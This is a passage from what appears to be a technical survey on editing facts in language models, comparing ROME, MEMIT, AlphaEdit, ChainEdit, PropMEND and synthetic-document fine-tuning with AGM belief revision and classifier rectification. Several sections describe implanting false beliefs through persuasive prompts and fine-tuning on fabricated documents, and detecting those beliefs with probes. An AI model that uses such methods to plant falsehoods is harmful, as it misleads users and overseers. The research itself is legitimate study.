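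Projection alone also gives an editor no information about what follows from an edit. JNO, the method introduced in *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, adds that information and uses AlphaEdit to write the weights. Before changing anything, JNO applies logical rules to list related facts that should change, collects others that should stay, and chooses new values for the edit and its consequences together. On LLaMA-3, this raised logical generalization from AlphaEdit's 60.5 per cent to 72.1, and relation specificity from 55.7 to 72.4. Removing the term that coordinates the new values lowered each measure of propagation by about 11 points, and removing the term that protects preserved facts lowered relation specificity by 16 points. JNO also rejects about 4 per cent of the requested edits as too risky, which AGM's success postulate would not permit. These are the developers' own tests, but the design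 is informative apart from the scores, because the rules work out the consequences outside the model and the editor then writes each one into the weights as a further edit.

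## Do the failures come from the editing method or from changing weights at all?

Some methods use worked examples in the prompt, a list of the new fact's consequences, an editor trained to propagate facts, or thousands of documents that treat the fact as true. On at least one test, each propagates the fact better than small local edits such as those made by ROME and MEMIT.

However, a high score may arise because the designer worked out the consequences in advance, or because the model works them out from its prompt when it answers. Showing that a weight update respects logical consequence would require an update that starts from the fact alone and produces a model that answers correctly about what follows from it.

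### Leaving the weights alone

The simplest alternative to changing weights is to state the new fact in the prompt. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds worked examples, each with a new fact, a question that depends on it, the reasoning and the answer. In one example, the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and the reasoning goes from Kemper to Croatia to its head of state. By default, the prompt includes five examples from MQuAKE, and the method favours those most similar to the question.

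The table gives accuracy in per cent. Vicuna is a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Model and method | MQuAKE, counterfactual | MQuAKE, real changes | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.1 | 11.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 12.3 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, fact in the prompt | 67.2 | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-J, RIPPLECOT | 81.7 | 83.2 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna, ROME | 12.2 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| Vicuna, MEMIT | 9.0 | 5.8 | 59.3 |
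| Vicuna, fact in the prompt | 20.6 | 30.7 | 82.0 |
| Vicuna, RIPPLECOT | 87.3 | 78.9 | 89.8 |

The worked examples help a great deal on MQuAKE, perhaps partly because they come from the same benchmark as the questions. A plain instruction to think step by step did not help GPT-J on the counterfactual set, where it scored 59.3. On RippleEdits, GPT-J did no better with worked examples than after a ROME or MEMIT edit. There is also some reason to be cautious about the figures, since the paper gives two different scores (41.2 and 20.3) for a rival method on what appears to be the same test.

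Even so, the MQuAKE results indicate that GPT-J's limited ability to reason explains only part of the earlier failures. A model that answers a two-hop question correctly from its prompt must know the second fact and be able to combine it with the first. GPT-J evidently could do this for most of the questions it failed after a ROME or MEMIT edit.

None of this shows that the model has revised its beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective one. With that prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 used the false fact in practical tasks and in reasoning about its consequences. But it often dropped the fact when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the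 prompt?*, found that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. This looks more like supposing the fact than accepting it. A model can also draw consequences from something it only supposes, so it can pass tests of closure without having revised its beliefs.

### Adding the consequences to the list of edits

*ChainEdit* works out some of the consequences before it edits the weights. It first searches Wikidata for patterns that often connect the same two things, which produced 3,120 candidate rules. For example, a person's mother is very often the spouse of that person's father. The language model then rates whether each rule is generally true, and the method keeps those rated "true" or "usually true". Some human selection followed, but it made little difference to the scores.

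Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice (the names come from the paper's example). The rule about mothers applies, so *ChainEdit* queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model returns "Mary", the method adds a second edit making Mary the mother of Alice, and MEMIT writes both facts into the weights.

The rules don't always determine what should change. If an edit makes two people siblings, the rule that siblings share a father could mean changing the second person's father to match the first's, or the reverse. *ChainEdit* can represent both options but leaves the choice to the user or another system. In AGM, the ranking of possible worlds determines this kind of choice, so here the designer or user has to supply part of the ranking.

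JNO, from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, plans the new values for such a list together. Let kᵢ be the key for fact i, vᵢ its planned value and oᵢ its new object. JNO chooses the values that minimise

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first term pushes each value toward producing the right object. The second limits how far each value moves, and the limit is stricter when the fact's key is close to a key that the edit should not affect (dᵢ is the largest absolute cosine between the fact's key and any such key). The last term pushes the planned values of two edited facts to be similar when their keys are similar, which is when sᵢⱼ is large. This makes the plan easier to carry out, because a matrix has to change a lot to return very different values for nearly identical keys.

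The table shows percentages for the two approaches on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first two rows come from *ChainEdit* and the rest from *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, which gave ROME, MEMIT and JNO the same list of related facts to edit.

| Method | Edit succeeded | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, edit alone | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
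| MEMIT, with *ChainEdit* | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 37.0 |
| ROME, with related facts | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT, with related facts | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

With *ChainEdit*'s rules, MEMIT gained 40 points on logical generalization but only 3 on compositionality. One would expect this difference if the gain came from the list of edits the rules produce. The rules can produce a triple such as (Alice, mother, Mary), which MEMIT can write into the weights and the benchmark can then test. They don't produce an edit for every description that might refer to Alice, or for every further fact about Mary.

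The extra edits also lowered MEMIT's success on the original edit by about ten points, because the facts about Alice's father and mother have nearly the same key and so interfere with each other. A variant of MEMIT that merges edits with the same subject restored success to 98.2 per cent and raised logical generalization to 61.5.

In both studies MEMIT scored about 58 on logical generalization once it had a list of related facts, which suggests that having the list matters more than how the designer compiled it. But the comparison is rough, because *ChainEdit* undid each edit before making the next, while the other study made 839 edits in sequence. In that study MEMIT changed 58 per cent of related facts correctly on GPT-J even without a list, so the list may have contributed less there.

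JNO outperformed MEMIT with the same list of facts, so the method of writing the facts matters too. Its lead doesn't depend on rejecting risky edits, because a version that accepted every request still scored 66.4 on logical generalization and 66.5 on relation specificity. JNO's gain on compositionality might mean that edits propagate beyond the listed facts, but the study did not hold out a separate set of consequences to test this. It also acknowledges that a finite list cannot guarantee correct propagation to facts outside it.

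*ChainEdit* separates what the edit contributes from what the model does when it answers by putting the connecting fact in the prompt, so that only one premise has to come from the edited weights. With the merged variant of MEMIT and no added edits, this raised the score on compositional questions from 33.2 to 68.4 per cent, but raised logical generalization only from 19.3 to 33.1 per cent. The edited model could therefore often combine the new fact with one given in the prompt, but it seldom applied rules, such as those about families, by itself.

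### An editor trained to propagate

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether updating a model with a new fact can also update what follows from that fact. It builds on MEND, which trains a second network, the editor, so that the updated model answers rephrased versions of the new fact correctly and keeps its unrelated answers unchanged. PropMEND replaces the rephrased versions with questions about the fact's consequences.

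Write f for the text of a new fact, and qᵢ and aᵢ for the P questions and answers that depend on it. The editor receives the gradient of −log p(f) and turns it into a weight change. Training then adjusts the editor to minimise

−(1/P) Σ log p̃(aᵢ | qᵢ),

where p̃ is the probability under the changed weights, together with MEND's penalty for altering unrelated answers. Once trained, the editor receives only the text of the new fact. It gets no list of consequences, and the model's prompt contains only the question.

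Liu and colleagues first trained and tested it on RippleEdits with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A model can answer many of the benchmark's questions by repeating words from the edit, so they separated those questions from the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column covers facts that should not change.

| Method | Should change, answer in the edit | Should change, answer not in the edit | Should stay, answer not in the edit |
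|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

Fine-tuning and MEND taught the model to repeat the new object but had no useful effect on questions that required another fact. PropMEND matched prompting on those questions, although both scores were low, partly because the small model lacked many of the other facts. PropMEND also scored well above the unedited model on facts that should stay the same. Preserving old answers could not raise that score, so the editor had probably also learned something general about the benchmark's questions, which may have inflated its other scores.

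Liu and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test, Controlled RippleEdit. Each new fact links an invented person or company to several well-known things. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. To name the currency of his birth country, the model has to combine this story with a fact it had already learned. The locality questions cover only the well-known things, such as what currency the United States uses.

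They edited a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied how much the test resembled the editor's training. Some tests used well-known entities that were absent from that training, others used relations (such as currency or capital) that were absent from it, and the hardest test used both. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Propagation, nothing new | New entities | New relations | Both new | Locality, nothing new | Locality, both new |
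|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 86.2 | 81.5 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 | 93.6 | 85.8 |

On familiar entities and relations, PropMEND's weight changes propagated new facts as well as putting the story in the prompt did, without harming locality. This is direct evidence against the claim that a weight update can never propagate to a fact's consequences. But when both the entities and the relations were new, most of the advantage disappeared. The model could still answer about half of those questions with the story in the prompt, so it had most of the necessary knowledge.

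The locality scores also show that collateral change can occur without changing the weights. When both the entities and the relations were new, putting the story in the prompt lowered accuracy on the simple questions by almost ten points, more than either weight editor did. MEMIT barely lowered that accuracy, but it also did little to propagate the story.

This test is fairly easy in AGM's terms because the model has no earlier beliefs about Adam Jacobson. Learning the story requires only expansion, whereas the counterfactual edits in RippleEdits and MQuAKE require revision.

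### Thousands of documents that assume the fact

Synthetic-document fine-tuning teaches a model a fact in roughly the way it learned its other facts. Slocum and colleagues use a version of a method that Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced earlier in 2025. It begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then writes many documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Fine-tuning the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, teaches it the fact.

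The description adds background, reasons and possible implications to the fact, and it answers questions that the fact alone leaves open. The designer chooses these answers too, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether something else would keep it the same.

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, one at a time, on Llama 3.3. They compared synthetic documents with persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, the method that keeps weight changes away from preserved keys. To measure what they call the depth of a belief, they gave the model practical tasks, causal questions and estimation problems that depend on the fact only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate the bakery's maintenance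 costs.

Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with the false fact. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of question, even though Slocum and colleagues had split the whole description into separate statements and applied each one as an edit. The edits often established one aspect or consequence of the fact but didn't produce a coherent belief.

The beliefs from documents also held up better when challenged. The model mostly kept the implanted fact when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. It also mostly kept the fact through four rounds of debate, often citing details from the documents to defend it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the belief.

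The method worked better for more plausible facts. It worked best for events after the model's training data ended, such as a supposed decision by Indonesia in January 2025 to withdraw its application to join BRICS. It also worked for many false claims about earlier events. Facts that contradict basic science were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. An agent with a consistent belief set could not give both responses. AGM's success postulate requires an agent to accept new information however implausible it is, so the agent must accept the inverse cube law as fully as the news about Indonesia.

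Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false. They then looked for a probe that could expose the implanted falsehoods, using an eight-billion-parameter model with 20 false and 20 true facts. This probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods it caught, since it may be detecting a quirk of the documents, such as their more frequent expressions of surprise.

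Training on the documents also causes collateral change. Without the web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model mentioned the implanted fact too readily in answers about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, and compared the average probabilities. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three standard tests of general ability stayed within noise of the original model's. A few ordinary locality questions about neighbouring facts could easily miss such a change.

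Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same depth of belief without training a new model for each fact. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tagged part of the prompt before each document. They then used the tag to give the model facts it had never seen. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9 per cent of the original Qwen3-8B's responses counted as belief, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

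For most kinds of fact, this model used the tagged fact in causal reasoning and estimates nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact alone, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and the scores were lower on two public datasets. Each new fact remained in the prompt, so the model still worked out its consequences when answering. The training had changed how the model treated tagged facts in general.

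### Richer training or a longer list?

One conclusion from these results is that the failures come from small, local updates and shrink as training becomes richer. The comparison between AlphaEdit and synthetic documents supports this most directly, since both started from the same description of the false world. Slocum and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on paraphrases of the description generalised less well than one trained on varied documents. On familiar entities and relations, PropMEND's updates propagated facts that MEMIT's updates to the same model did not. Changing more layers also helped. PropMEND scored 64.0 per cent on that test when it changed 14 layers, but 56.7 per cent when restricted to five middle-to-upper layers.

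The other conclusion is that scores improve only for the kinds of consequences that were listed in advance. This fits *ChainEdit* best, where the gain was large for consequences that the rules could list and slight for the others. It also fits a further experiment with PropMEND, in which Liu and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 30,000 examples and the editor from 163 million parameters to 3.4 billion, more than twice the size of the model it edits. Propagation on familiar entities and relations rose from 64.0 to 98.5 per cent. It rose to about 42 per cent when only the entities or only the relations were new, but barely changed when both were new, from 17.7 to 17.8 per cent. The editor does not list consequences when it makes an edit, but its success seems to depend on having been trained on similar ones. When Liu and colleagues trained the restricted version on rephrased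 facts instead of consequences, its score on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent.

Results from training on synthetic documents don't settle whether the failures come from the editing method or from changing weights at all. A model that revises its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs may have inferred the effect of hotter ovens, or the documents may have mentioned worn-out ovens. Varied documents put the fact in more contexts, but they are also likely to state more of its consequences. A better test would be to remove every document that mentions some type of consequence, train the model on the rest, and ask about that type. If the answers still changed correctly, the documents could not have supplied them directly.

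The evidence rules out weight changes as the cause of every failure. PropMEND's weight updates carried through to their consequences on familiar material, and a prompt caused collateral changes without altering any weights. There is much weaker evidence that an update can carry through to its consequences in general. The most informative test of this used new entities and new relations together. The same model answered 51.9 per cent of those questions with the story in its prompt and 17.7 per cent with the story in its weights.

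## Can minimal change be defined for a weight update?

Locality tests check whether a sample of other answers stayed the same after an edit. Minimal change is a stricter requirement, under which the editor should choose the update that changes the least among all those that would give the model the new answer. This requires a measure of how much an update changes, which could compare the old and new weights, activations, output distributions, or sets of sentences the model accepts. Which update is smallest often depends on the measure, and AGM doesn't specify which one to use.

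### Four ways to measure an update

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute, but it depends partly on how a network happens to encode a function. Consider a single unit that takes a number x and returns a·relu(bx), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With the weights (a, b) = (1, 1), the unit returns x for every positive x. With (10, 0.1) it computes exactly the same function. To double the output, an editor has to make the product ab equal 2. Starting from (1, 1), the nearest suitable pair is (√2, √2), at a distance of

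√((√2 − 1)² + (√2 − 1)²) ≈ 0.59.

Starting from (10, 0.1), the editor only has to raise b to about 0.2, a distance of 0.10. From (100, 0.01), the distance is about 0.01. All three units behave like one another both before and after the edit, so the length of the step doesn't measure the change in behaviour.

Large models have the same freedom. In the feed-forward modules of the Llama models, for example, multiplying a row of one matrix by 10 and dividing the matching column of the next by 10 doesn't affect any output. ROME's edits don't depend on such rescaling, because ROME measures the change in a matrix's outputs for stored keys. The rescaling makes one component of every key ten times larger and the matching column of W ten times smaller, and these factors cancel in ROME's formula. AlphaEdit also penalises ‖Δ‖², the squared length of the weight change, so its edits do depend on the scaling.

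Measuring activations has a different weakness because later layers may amplify changes in one direction and ignore changes in another. Suppose they use only the first component of a value and multiply it by 10. Changing the value by (0, 5) then has no effect on the output, while changing it by (0.5, 0) shifts the output by 5. Yet the first change is ten times larger when measured by activation distance.

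Output distributions are closer to what users care about, but the measured change depends on which prompts are chosen. On GPT-2 XL, for example, ROME appears to change less than constrained fine-tuning on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, but more on the CounterFact+ versions of the same prompts. Weighting prompts by how often people use them would not solve the problem, because an update that ruined the model's knowledge of a rarely discussed country would then count as tiny.

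AGM is about accepted sentences, so applying it to a language model requires a probability threshold for acceptance. If the threshold is 0.5, an edit that lowers the probability of a true answer from 0.95 to 0.55 removes no belief, but one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

Even when the belief sets are known, they can be compared in more than one way. Aravanis defines two distances. The first is the smallest number of atomic sentences on which a world allowed by one belief set differs from a world allowed by the other. The second is the set of worlds that exactly one of the two allows, and its size can be counted. An agent might believe only that the Louvre is in Paris, that Rome is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is made of iron. She might then come to reject all three claims, or she might lose every opinion about them. The first distance is 3 if she rejects the claims and 0 if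 she loses her opinions, since an agent with no opinions still allows the world her old beliefs described. The second is 2 worlds if she rejects the claims and 7 if she loses her opinions. The two distances therefore rank these changes in opposite orders.

### Revisions that satisfy AGM

Belief revision theory does not identify the right distance, because most edits contradict the model's earlier outputs, and the theory's postulates allow very different outcomes for such edits.

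Full-meet revision is the extreme case of loss. It ranks all the worlds that the agent had ruled out as equally plausible, so when φ contradicts K,

K∗φ = Cn(φ).

If an agent who revises this way learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, she keeps only that belief and its logical consequences. She no longer believes that the Louvre is in Paris or that Rome is in Italy, so she can't conclude that the tower is in Italy. Her revision still satisfies all eight postulates. An editor that worked this way would fail almost every test of locality or propagation.

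Going to the other extreme doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method, maxichoice contraction, that gives up a belief while keeping as many of the others as logic permits, and says that it has implausible properties. One is that an agent who gives up ¬φ this way and then adds φ ends up with a firm opinion on every question the language can express, including those on which she had none before. For example, she would be certain whether somebody moved the tower to Rome last year or Gustave Eiffel built it there. This happens because she must admit at least one possible world in which φ is true to stop believing ¬φ. She loses as little as possible by admitting only one, but that world is then all she has left when she adds φ.

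Dalal's operator, which Aravanis also discusses, looks more sensible. It ranks a world by the smallest number of atomic sentences on which it differs from a world the agent allows. Suppose there are three atomic sentences: that the tower is in Rome, that Rome is in Italy, and that the tower is in Italy. At first the agent accepts the second and rejects the other two. When she learns that the tower is in Rome, the nearest world differs only on that sentence, so she still believes that Rome is in Italy and that the tower is not in Italy. Model editors often produce this pattern. It violates neither closure nor any other postulate, because the rule that links a city to its country is a fact of geography, not a law of logic.

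Suppose, then, that the new information includes the rule. Two worlds now tie for nearest, with two changes each. In one, the tower is in Italy along with Rome. In the other, neither Rome nor the tower is in Italy. The agent ends up with no view about which country the tower is in, or even Rome. To conclude that the tower is in Italy, she also has to hold her belief about Rome's country more firmly than her belief about the tower's. Peter Gärdenfors proposed a ranking of this kind, called epistemic entrenchment, in which laws of nature generally outrank single facts because they explain more. But both of these beliefs are about single facts, so ranking laws above facts doesn't determine which one she should hold more firmly.

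Results like these have led some philosophers to question whether AGM is a theory of minimal change. Hans Rott, who calls full-meet revision "amnesic", has argued that the theory doesn't enforce minimal change, and that people attach it to the theory as a dogma. If he is right, researchers can't derive a locality test for model editing from the eight postulates without some further condition.

### Relevance and separate subject matter

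Belief revision theorists treat the disturbance of unrelated beliefs as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, a rival to AGM's account of giving up beliefs, giving up at least one of the two forces her to give up the other as well, which the encyclopedia calls highly implausible.

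In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a condition, relevance, that protects beliefs unrelated to the new information during revision. Suppose that K = Cn(χ ∧ ψ), where χ and ψ have no atomic sentences in common, and that φ uses only the atomic sentences of χ. Then K∗φ must still contain ψ. Full-meet revision violates this whenever φ contradicts K and ψ is not a tautology. Dalal's operator satisfies it, because changing the truth values of ψ's atomic sentences would add to the number of changes without helping to make φ true.

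In the Eiffel Tower edit, χ would cover where the tower is and which countries Paris and Rome are in, and ψ would cover the Louvre's location, the tower's height and its iron construction. Relevance then requires all of ψ to survive, which is roughly what researchers mean by locality. ψ includes the tower's height because two facts about the same thing can still be separate subject matter. ROME can't easily treat such facts separately, since it looks up both with nearly the same key.

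But the condition gives this result only if the rules of geography are already in place. If the new information given to the agent with three atomic beliefs leaves out the rule, each of her beliefs can be its own subject matter. "The tower is in Rome" shares no atomic sentence with "The tower is not in Italy", so relevance requires her to go on believing that the tower is not in Italy. This rules out the propagation that RippleEdits tests. If the rule comes with the edit, the three sentences belong to the same subject matter and relevance permits all of them to change. Deciding which facts are separate therefore requires first deciding which rules connect them, and listing an edit's consequences requires the same rules.

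Which beliefs count as separate also depends on the agent. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in Paris can come to believe that the tower is in Rome without changing her belief about the Louvre. A traveller who knows only that they are in the same city has a single belief about both, so when she hears that the tower is in Rome, she should conclude that the Louvre is there too. Nobody knows how to divide a language model's beliefs in this way. An experimenter who counts a change in the model's answer about the Louvre as collateral is assuming that the model resembles the first person.

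### When the new fact fits many worlds

Relevance also doesn't determine how the relevant beliefs should change. In the example from Hase and colleagues, an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots but doesn't determine whose nationality changes. An AGM agent can suspend judgement. If she ranks the worlds where both are American and the worlds where both are Canadian as equally plausible, she believes that they are both American or both Canadian, without believing either one in particular.

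A language model can't suspend judgement so easily, because it has to assign some probability to "American" after the words "Obama's nationality is". A tie between possible worlds doesn't determine that probability, and Hase and colleagues say that the right value is unclear. They trace the difficulty to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed judging such cases by which possible world is most similar to the actual one. His approach gives satisfying answers for only some examples, because denying a fact typically leaves many worlds open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, there would be several places they might live and little reason to prefer any of them.

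An edit that minimised a distance between weights or activations would still determine an answer to the question about Obama. That answer would depend on the scale of the weights and the overlap of the keys, which are unrelated to where either man is from.

The same evidence can also rationally lead two agents to different conclusions if they start with different background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence about ravens. The evidence is strong if the apple is the last unexamined object in a world where every raven so far was black, and negligible if billions of objects are left to check. How much an agent should learn from the apple depends on how many objects she thought there were. Hase and colleagues know of no work on editing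 that takes a model's background beliefs into account when judging its answers after an edit. Without knowing those beliefs, an evaluator cannot tell whether a surprising answer is a failure of revision or a reasonable conclusion from an unusual starting point.

### Postulates for editing a classifier

Some of these difficulties disappear if the trained system is simple enough to describe fully in a table. A Boolean classifier sorts cases described by yes-or-no features into two classes, and researchers can convert several kinds of trained model, including some neural networks, into this form. In *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023) set out to define a rational edit to such a classifier.

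In their main example, a bank's classifier grants loans only to applicants who have a high income, own their home and have no debts. Alice, an experienced employee, disagrees with it about three customers. Bob has a low income and doesn't own his home, but he has no debts and has repaid an earlier loan. Cindy and Dan have identical profiles. Each has a low income, owns a home, has debts and has repaid an earlier loan. Alice is certain that anyone with either profile should get a loan.

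Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates gives the wrong result if we treat the classifier as a formula φ, true of exactly the profiles it approves, and revise it by a formula μ, true of exactly the new examples. Postulate R2 requires the result to be φ ∧ μ whenever φ and μ are compatible. Suppose the new examples are Bob, whom the bank currently rejects, and one applicant it already approves. The formulas are compatible because both are true of that applicant, but φ ∧ μ is true of her alone. The revised classifier would still reject Bob, whom the edit was supposed to help, and would also reject everyone it used to approve except her.

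Schwind and colleagues trace the problem to what the formulas represent. Only one of the worlds that a belief set allows can be the actual world, so learning more means ruling some out. A classifier, however, can be right to approve many profiles at once, because many customers can deserve loans. They drop the consistency postulate for the same reason, since a formula that is true of no profile is simply a classifier that rejects everybody. They write φ⋄μ for the edited classifier and propose four postulates.

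- (P1) The edited classifier approves every new example.
- (P2) If the classifier already approved all the new examples, the edit changes nothing.
- (P3) The result doesn't depend on how anyone writes φ and μ, only on which profiles they are true of.
- (P4) If φ⋄μ also approves some further examples ψ, then editing by μ and ψ together gives the same result as editing by μ alone.

P1 corresponds to success and P3 to syntax independence, while P2 and P4 are the minimal change conditions. The table applies five operators to the loan example, which has four features and 16 possible profiles. The original classifier approves two of these profiles. All five operators satisfy all four postulates.

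| Operator | Who gets a loan after the edit | Profiles approved | Old approvals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Everyone approved before, plus the two new profiles | 4 | 2 |
| Trivial | Everyone | 16 | 2 |
| Drastic | Only the two new profiles | 2 | 0 |
| Dilation | Anyone with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 | 2 |
| Min-generalization | Anyone who has repaid a loan and either owns a home or has no debts | 6 | 1 |

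The basic operator adds the new profiles to the list of approved ones and approves no others. The trivial operator approves every profile if the classifier got any example wrong. The drastic operator resembles full-meet revision and discards the old rule. The last two operators measure distance by the number of features on which profiles differ. Dilation extends approval outwards from the old approvals until it covers every new example, while min-generalization approves the profiles that lie between each new example and the closest old approval.

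The postulates permit all of these results, though a bank would care a great deal which one it got. P2 applies only when the new examples don't conflict with the classifier, and P4 compares the results of different edits, so neither limits how the first conflicting example may change the rest of the classifier. AGM leaves the same gap, but here it appears in a setting with no hidden beliefs and only 16 cases to check. Schwind and colleagues leave it open on purpose, because learning from examples requires some generalisation and they don't want to prescribe how much.

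They also show that a second reasonable edit can undo the first. After dilation, the bank approves anyone with a high income, a home or no debts. Alice then considers Emir, who owns a home but has a low income, debts and no repaid loan, and is sure the bank should refuse him. The mirror image of dilation extends refusals until they include Emir, and the resulting classifier requires at least two of the three advantages. Bob, Cindy and Dan have one each, so the bank refuses them again. Each operator satisfies the postulates for its own kind of example, but applying the two in sequence does not preserve the first correction.

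P1 assumes that the new examples are certainly right. In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (2025), Schwind, Inoue and colleagues drop that assumption, because fully adopting each noisy example would cause large changes at every step. They use improvement operators, which make a claim slightly more plausible each time the agent receives it, so the agent believes it only after enough repetitions. A simple one adds 1 to the implausibility score of every world that contradicts the claim. In their tests, a classifier trained this way slightly outperformed naive Bayes, a standard simple method. Each change is small, but the agent may not believe a claim it has just received. In model editing, that would normally count as a failure, because the model would still give its old answer.

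### Rectification, where minimal change has one answer

A stricter condition can make minimal change precise. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2021), in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, consider correcting a classifier with a set of rules T that an expert trusts more than the training data. They also find that the result of ordinary revision can fail to classify every case. Suppose a classifier approves exactly the applicants who have a high income and own a home, while the expert's rule approves exactly those who have a high income and don't own one. The two are compatible only if nobody has a high income and nobody gets a loan. R2 therefore requires that conclusion, which provides no decision for an applicant with a high income.

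Their alternative, rectification, has six postulates. Three of them require the result to still classify every possible case, to agree with T wherever T definitely classifies a case, and to leave a case's old classification unchanged if it already agrees with T. The other three cover contradictory rules, differences in wording, and variables that don't affect the classification.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2022), in *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers*, prove that when there is only one label to assign, such as whether to grant a loan, exactly one operator satisfies all six. This follows from considering each case separately. If T gives a verdict on a case and the classifier disagrees, the classifier's verdict must switch to the only other value, and otherwise it must stay the same.

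In a second version of the loan story, a rather odd classifier grants loans to applicants with a high income and no repaid loan, and to applicants with a low income and debts. Alice's two rules are to grant a loan to anyone with a low income and no debts, and to refuse anyone who hasn't repaid a previous loan.

| Income | Repaid a loan | Debts | Classifier | Alice's rules | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
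| High | No | No | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | No | Yes | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Yes | No | Refuse | No verdict | Refuse |
| High | Yes | Yes | Refuse | No verdict | Refuse |
| Low | No | No | Refuse | Contradictory | Refuse |
| Low | No | Yes | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low (Bob) | Yes | No | Refuse | Grant | Grant |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Grant | No verdict | Grant |

Four of the eight verdicts change, and each change is necessary. In the third row, however, the bank still refuses an applicant with a high income, a repaid loan and no debts, although it now lends to Bob, who differs only in having a lower income. None of Alice's rules covers that applicant, and rectification does not extend the decision about Bob to similar cases. Schwind and colleagues object to the method because it permits no generalisation from examples. A designer can do the generalising instead by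 writing more general rules into T, much as *ChainEdit* adds consequences to its list of edits.

Uniqueness also fails once there are two labels. If T corrects the second label of some case, the postulates allow the first label either to stay the same or to change too. Coste-Marquis and Marquis consider this reasonable because the labels might depend on each other. If the first label were the tower's country and the second its city, rectification could either change the country to Italy or leave it as France.

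Rectification is not a special case of AGM revision. Every rectification operator satisfies the postulates for consistency and syntax independence, but none satisfies R1, R2, R5 or R6, which cover success and minimal change. The fifth row of the table shows why success fails. Alice's two rules classify an applicant with a low income, no debts and no repaid loan in opposite ways, so together they imply that no such person exists. An agent who believed both rules would have to accept that conclusion, but a classifier must still classify such an applicant, so it can't imply everything in T.

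### Describing an update after the fact

Against this, one could point to a theorem that seems to bring network training back within AGM. Aravanis studies networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose single output counts as 1 above some threshold. Such a network computes a Boolean function. He represents the function by a belief set K whose worlds are the inputs that produce a 1. Let K₁ and K₂ be the belief sets before and after any update to the network's weights during training. Then there are sentences φ₁ and φ₂ such that

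K₂ = (K₁ ∗ φ₁) ÷ φ₂,

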